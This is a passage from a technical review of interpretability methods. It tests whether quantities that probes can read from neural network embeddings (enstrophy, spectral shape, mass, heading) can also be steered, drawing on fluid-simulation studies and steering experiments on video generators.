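If the output changes, the network depends on something the deletion removed, but this may not be mass. For example, a network might use only size and have an embedding made up of A (size plus noise) and B (mass plus noise). Erasing mass with LEACE lowers the R² of a size probe from 0.86 to 0.19, so the output would change a lot. Erasing only the residual mass leaves the probe's R² at 0.83, so this is a fairer test of whether the network uses mass beyond size.

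If deleting the mass direction doesn't change the output, the network may still use mass, because the deletion may have missed a copy. Joseph and colleagues found that beyond about a third of the way through a video network, many patches of the video redundantly encode the heading of a moving ball. Deleting the heading from the ball's patches would leave copies in other patches that later layers could use. Linear erasure can also leave copies that are encoded nonlinearly.

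Steering means adding a vector to the embedding and measuring how the output changes. If a box in a generated video then moves as if it were heavier, the later layers respond to that vector. If nothing changes, the analyst may have added too small a vector or chosen the wrong direction, since a probe's weights can point far from the direction in which the embedding changes with mass.

A change in the output can be misleading too. Pushing an embedding along the direction, or deleting the direction from it, may create an embedding that no real input would produce. The later layers' response to it may then be weak evidence of how they process real inputs. For example, when headings form a ring, a straight line from "left" to "right" passes through the empty centre. *What, Where, and How* (2026) warns of the same problem with straight paths between the embeddings of two moments in a video.

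### Three studies of simulated fluids

Modgil tested the three claims on simulations of a swirling two-dimensional fluid, in which energy and other quantities can be calculated exactly. Modgil pre-registered the studies, fixing the hypotheses, pass marks and analysis code before opening the test data. A small network converted each frame into an 8 × 8 map with 128 numbers at each location, and the embedding was the average over the map.

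The main quantity was enstrophy, which measures how strongly the fluid spins. Enstrophy and most of the other quantities fall as the flow dies away, so an embedding that recorded only elapsed time would seem to encode them. The flows started either as separate vortices or as random fields. Modgil therefore regressed out elapsed time crossed with the type of starting field, which gives each type its own time trend.

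Enstrophy also rises with the overall strength of the flow, which even an untrained network records. Modgil therefore required a gain on the Okubo–Weiss fraction, the share of the area where rotation outweighs stretching, because this fraction stays the same when the whole flow becomes stronger.

The first study tested whether a JEPA trained to predict the flow organizes its embedding around physical quantities. One control was an untrained network. Another was a JEPA trained on the same starting fields but with non-physical motion, in which each wave component fades and shifts at its own random rate. A third network received no information about time and learned only to give similar embeddings to shifted, rotated or mirrored copies of a frame. The table gives the R² of linear probes, except in the last row, which gives prominence.

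| Quantity | Untrained | JEPA | Non-physical JEPA | Single-frame network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enstrophy | 0.727 | 0.930 | 0.956 | 0.973 |
| Palinstrophy (how sharply the spin varies in space) | 0.437 | 0.746 | 0.802 | 0.900 |
| Number of vortices | 0.531 | 0.752 | 0.789 | 0.842 |
| Okubo–Weiss fraction | 0.456 | 0.507 | 0.504 | 0.673 |
| Rate of energy loss | 0.134 | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.191 |
| Viscosity, from two frames | 0.481 | 0.457 | 0.522 | 0.699 |
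| Prominence of enstrophy | 0.514 | 0.356 | 0.470 | 0.486 |

Modgil measured prominence using flows without viscosity, in which enstrophy stays constant. Modgil first found the three directions along which the representations varied least within each simulation, relative to how much they varied between simulations. The prominence score is the highest correlation between enstrophy and any of these three directions.

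The verdict was "not supported". The JEPA improved on the untrained network by at least 0.20 for three quantities, but not for the Okubo–Weiss fraction, and it also failed the tests for viscosity and prominence. With only the untrained baseline, an analyst might have concluded from the first three rows that the network had learned physics by predicting the flow. But the non-physical JEPA scored even higher on those rows, so real fluid dynamics were clearly not necessary for high probe scores. Its prediction task was somewhat easier, however, because its training data changed more slowly.

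### When enstrophy becomes prominent

The second study followed up an unexpected prominence score of 0.821 from a network trained to predict the future flow directly instead of an embedding of it. Energy could have explained this score, since energy and enstrophy usually rise together, so Modgil simulated 300 flows with the same starting energy. The network scored 0.979 on them, compared with 0.177 for an untrained one, so energy did not explain the result.

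Further exploration suggested that prediction wasn't necessary either. Autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct a frame, also made enstrophy prominent. Adding VICReg, a training penalty that keeps the embedding's coordinates varied and uncorrelated, made it less prominent. Modgil tested both findings on newly trained networks and unseen data. Untrained networks scored 0.380 for prominence.

| What the autoencoder reconstructs | Prominence | Prominence with VICReg | Probe R² | Probe R² with VICReg |
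|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 0.860 | 0.522 | 0.862 | 0.933 |
| Vorticity (local spin) | 0.799 | 0.650 | 0.806 | 0.955 |

Both autoencoders passed the test for prominence. VICReg had to lower the prominence score by at least 0.20 in both, but it lowered the vorticity score by only 0.149, so the verdict was "partially supported". VICReg made enstrophy less prominent but easier to read, which shows that a probe score can't be used as a measure of prominence. The reason prominence fell is less clear, because VICReg also made the reconstructions about 25 times worse.

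Moving embeddings along a prominent direction did not necessarily change the model's output much. During the exploration, Modgil moved the embeddings of the flow-predicting networks two standard deviations each way along their enstrophy directions. The enstrophy of the predicted flow changed by about 1–5%. In two of the three networks, this change was within the range produced by random directions.

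### A direction that reads spectral shape and moves nothing

The third study was an attempt to build steerable directions. Modgil first searched for them among the first four principal components of the embedding in each of 21 existing networks. None of these 84 directions changed the decoded flow by more than 0.086 log units (about 9%) per standard deviation.

Modgil also fitted a direction to predict spectral shape, which describes whether the flow's energy is in large swirls or small ones. The predictions had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the true spectral shape, but moving the embedding along the direction barely changed the spectral shape of the decoded flow. An untrained encoder reached a correlation of 0.96, so training contributed little to the predictions.

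The decoders may still have used spectral shape, since an autoencoder that reproduces a flow accurately must get the shape from its embedding somehow. The fitted direction came from an average over 64 locations, but the decoder needs the full map to place each vortex, so pushing every location the same way may not change the shape well. The direction may also have differed from the pattern, as probe weights often do. The experiment shows that an accurate probe can fail to supply a steering vector, not that the network ignores the quantity.

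Modgil then designed networks in which certain information could reach the decoder by only one reliable route. A second encoder compressed the flow into eight numbers that adjusted every stage of the decoder. The main encoder received the flow rescaled to a standard strength, so the decoder could get the true strength only from the eight numbers. Modgil also randomly distorted the main encoder's input, which made that encoder's information about spectral shape less reliable.

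Strength and spectral shape were correlated at −0.82 in the data, about as strongly as size and mass in the boxes, so the principal components of the eight numbers mixed the two. Projecting out the strength direction did not separate them either, because moving along the main remaining direction changed strength about as much as shape. Modgil instead measured how the output's strength responded to each of the eight numbers, and searched only among directions along which small moves left the strength unchanged.

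In the final test, all five newly trained networks had a steerable direction for strength, but only three had one for spectral shape. The pass mark was four, so the verdict was again "partially supported". Three control networks without the distortion had a direction for strength but none for shape, and untrained networks had neither. With only five networks tested, the true success rate for shape could be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

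All this evidence comes from one author, one simulator and one family of small networks, with three to five training runs behind each main result. The failure of the accurate probe direction came from the exploratory stage, not from a pre-registered test. The studies are good counterexamples to the assumption that readable quantities are steerable, but they don't show how often readable quantities can't be steered in large networks.

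### Criteria for steering mass

Modgil accepted a direction as steerable only if it met every requirement on two separate datasets. The last column lists the requirements adapted to a video generator that shows a puck striking a box.

| Requirement | Threshold in the fluid study | Equivalent for mass |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size | Strength and shape change by at least 0.2 log units in total per standard deviation, and steadily | The box becomes at least 0.2 log units (22%) heavier per standard deviation |
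| Selectivity | At least 70% of the change is in shape, or at least 80% in strength for a strength direction | Size, material, friction and the puck's initial speed stay fixed |
| Recovery after re-encoding | The new embedding moves by 0.5 to 2 times the intended amount, with a correlation of at least 0.9 | Encoding the new video raises the predicted mass by about the intended amount |
| Realism | The spectrum stays within its normal range, and at most 1% of frames contain grid artefacts | The box keeps its form and the motion still obeys ordinary mechanics |

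The realism check has to cover extreme cases as well as typical ones. Some of Modgil's early strength directions looked clean on average but turned 5–14% of frames into checkerboards when pushed to two standard deviations.

To check the effect size, the analyst should measure mass from the motion in the video, without using the probe that supplied the direction. If a puck of mass M slows from speed v to v′ and the box leaves at speed u, conservation of momentum gives

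m = M(v − v′) / u.

This formula needs no friction term if the analyst measures the speeds immediately before and after the collision. A direction that only makes the table rougher would shorten the slide without changing the measured mass.

Selectivity needs a stricter threshold for mass than for fluids. Suppose a direction increases a box's size by one standard deviation and its mass by 0.8, as is typical in the warehouse. Only 44% of the total change is in mass, so the direction fails the 70% test. But a direction that increases mass by 0.7 and size by 0.3 would pass, even though the change in size would account for about a third of the change in mass. The change in size should therefore be no larger than the error in measuring it.

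A residual direction can be unrelated to size in the embeddings and still change the size of the box in the output, just as Modgil's projected direction still changed the strength of the flow. So the analyst has to measure every nuisance variable in the generated video.

Changing the mass should also change its effects, such as how far a box slides. If the puck gives every box the same momentum, a box that is 0.2 log units heavier should slide 0.4 log units less far, or about a third less. A direction that raises the measured mass without shortening the slide would fail the realism test.

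### Whether steering tests the decoder

Steering may test the decoder more than the embedding, and the fluid studies partly support this objection. In an early design, a probe could read spectral shape from the compressed code with an R² of 0.95, but changing the code did not change the shape of the output. Modgil thinks the decoder was still getting the shape from the main encoder. Later, under stronger distortion, none of three networks passed all the criteria with one type of decoder, while all three passed with another that produced fewer grid artefacts.

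Whether a quantity is used depends on what processes the embedding. In a video generator, the later layers are part of the model, so steering shows whether the model itself uses the direction. But an image encoder such as DINOv3 produces no images, so the analyst has to train a decoder for it, and steering then shows what that decoder learned to use. Any claim about steerability should therefore name the decoder.

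Re-encoding the output offers some protection, because the original encoder must detect the intended change in it. Training a second decoder with a different architecture would show whether the result depends on the first decoder. For V-JEPA 2, an analyst could use the network's own prediction module instead of adding a decoder.

### Steering video networks

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) steered a version of VideoMAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of videos. It used 360 videos of possible and impossible events, such as an object disappearing behind a screen, in matched pairs, which limits confounding by appearance. A probe on layer 5 distinguished the two kinds with 70.1% accuracy. Adding the probe's weight vector to that layer raised the probe's estimated probability that a video was impossible to 1, and subtracting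 it lowered the probability to 0.

This does not show that VideoMAE uses the direction, because Alam measured the effect with the same probe that supplied the direction. Adding a probe's weights to the activations always raises that probe's score, even in an untrained network. Alam also concluded that the physics representation is localized at or before layer 5, because pushes at layers 6 to 11 had no effect. But those pushes could not have changed the reading at layer 5, since later layers cannot affect earlier ones.

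Pushes at layers 0 to 4 changed the probe's reading at layer 5, which is more informative, but Alam does not report the effect of pushing along random directions for comparison. A better test would measure what VideoMAE reconstructs after the push. The heading experiment on V-JEPA 2 has a similar limitation because it also measured a probe's reading, not the network's own predictions.

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, added random noise to one block of layers at a time during video generation and used probes to score how physically plausible the resulting video was. According to Kneifl and colleagues, the study found that the layers that most influenced the output were not the ones where plausibility was easiest to read. Random noise disturbs everything a layer encodes, so the experiment can locate influential layers but cannot test whether the model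 uses a particular direction.

Kneifl and colleagues' experiment is the most convincing of these because it measured motion in the generated videos. They chose 52 random starting points from which each of three video generators made a ball roll left. During the first quarter of the generation steps, they pushed one layer towards the probe direction for rolling right. As controls, they tried a prompt asking for rightward motion and a push in the opposite direction. The first three columns give the share of videos in which the ball rolled right.

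| Generator | Rightward push | Rightward prompt | Leftward push | Still clearly rolling left after leftward push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 45% | 30% | 0% | 77% |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 35% | 2% | 0% | 50% |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 31% | 4% | 0% | 33% |

The ball's heading was random in the probe's training videos and independent of its size and colour, so those properties are unlikely to explain the result. The leftward push also shows that disturbing the network does not by itself make balls roll right. However, this push often damaged the videos. In Open-Sora, two-thirds of the balls that had been rolling left no longer clearly rolled left after it.

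The successful direction had a separate vector for every patch and moment of the video. A ball rolling right also ends up in patches farther to the right, so the push may have worked partly by placing the ball there, without changing a more general representation of heading. When Kneifl and colleagues averaged the activations first and pushed every patch along one shared direction, weak pushes had almost no effect and strong ones ruined the video before the ball changed course.

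The same videos were unsuitable for testing mass. Probes on Wan 2.1 predicted the rolling ball's mass with an R² of 0.96, but every ball had the same density, so radius determined mass exactly. Even a perfectly steerable mass direction would have had to make the ball larger. A test of mass would need balls of equal radius and different density, in scenes such as collisions where the difference affects the motion.
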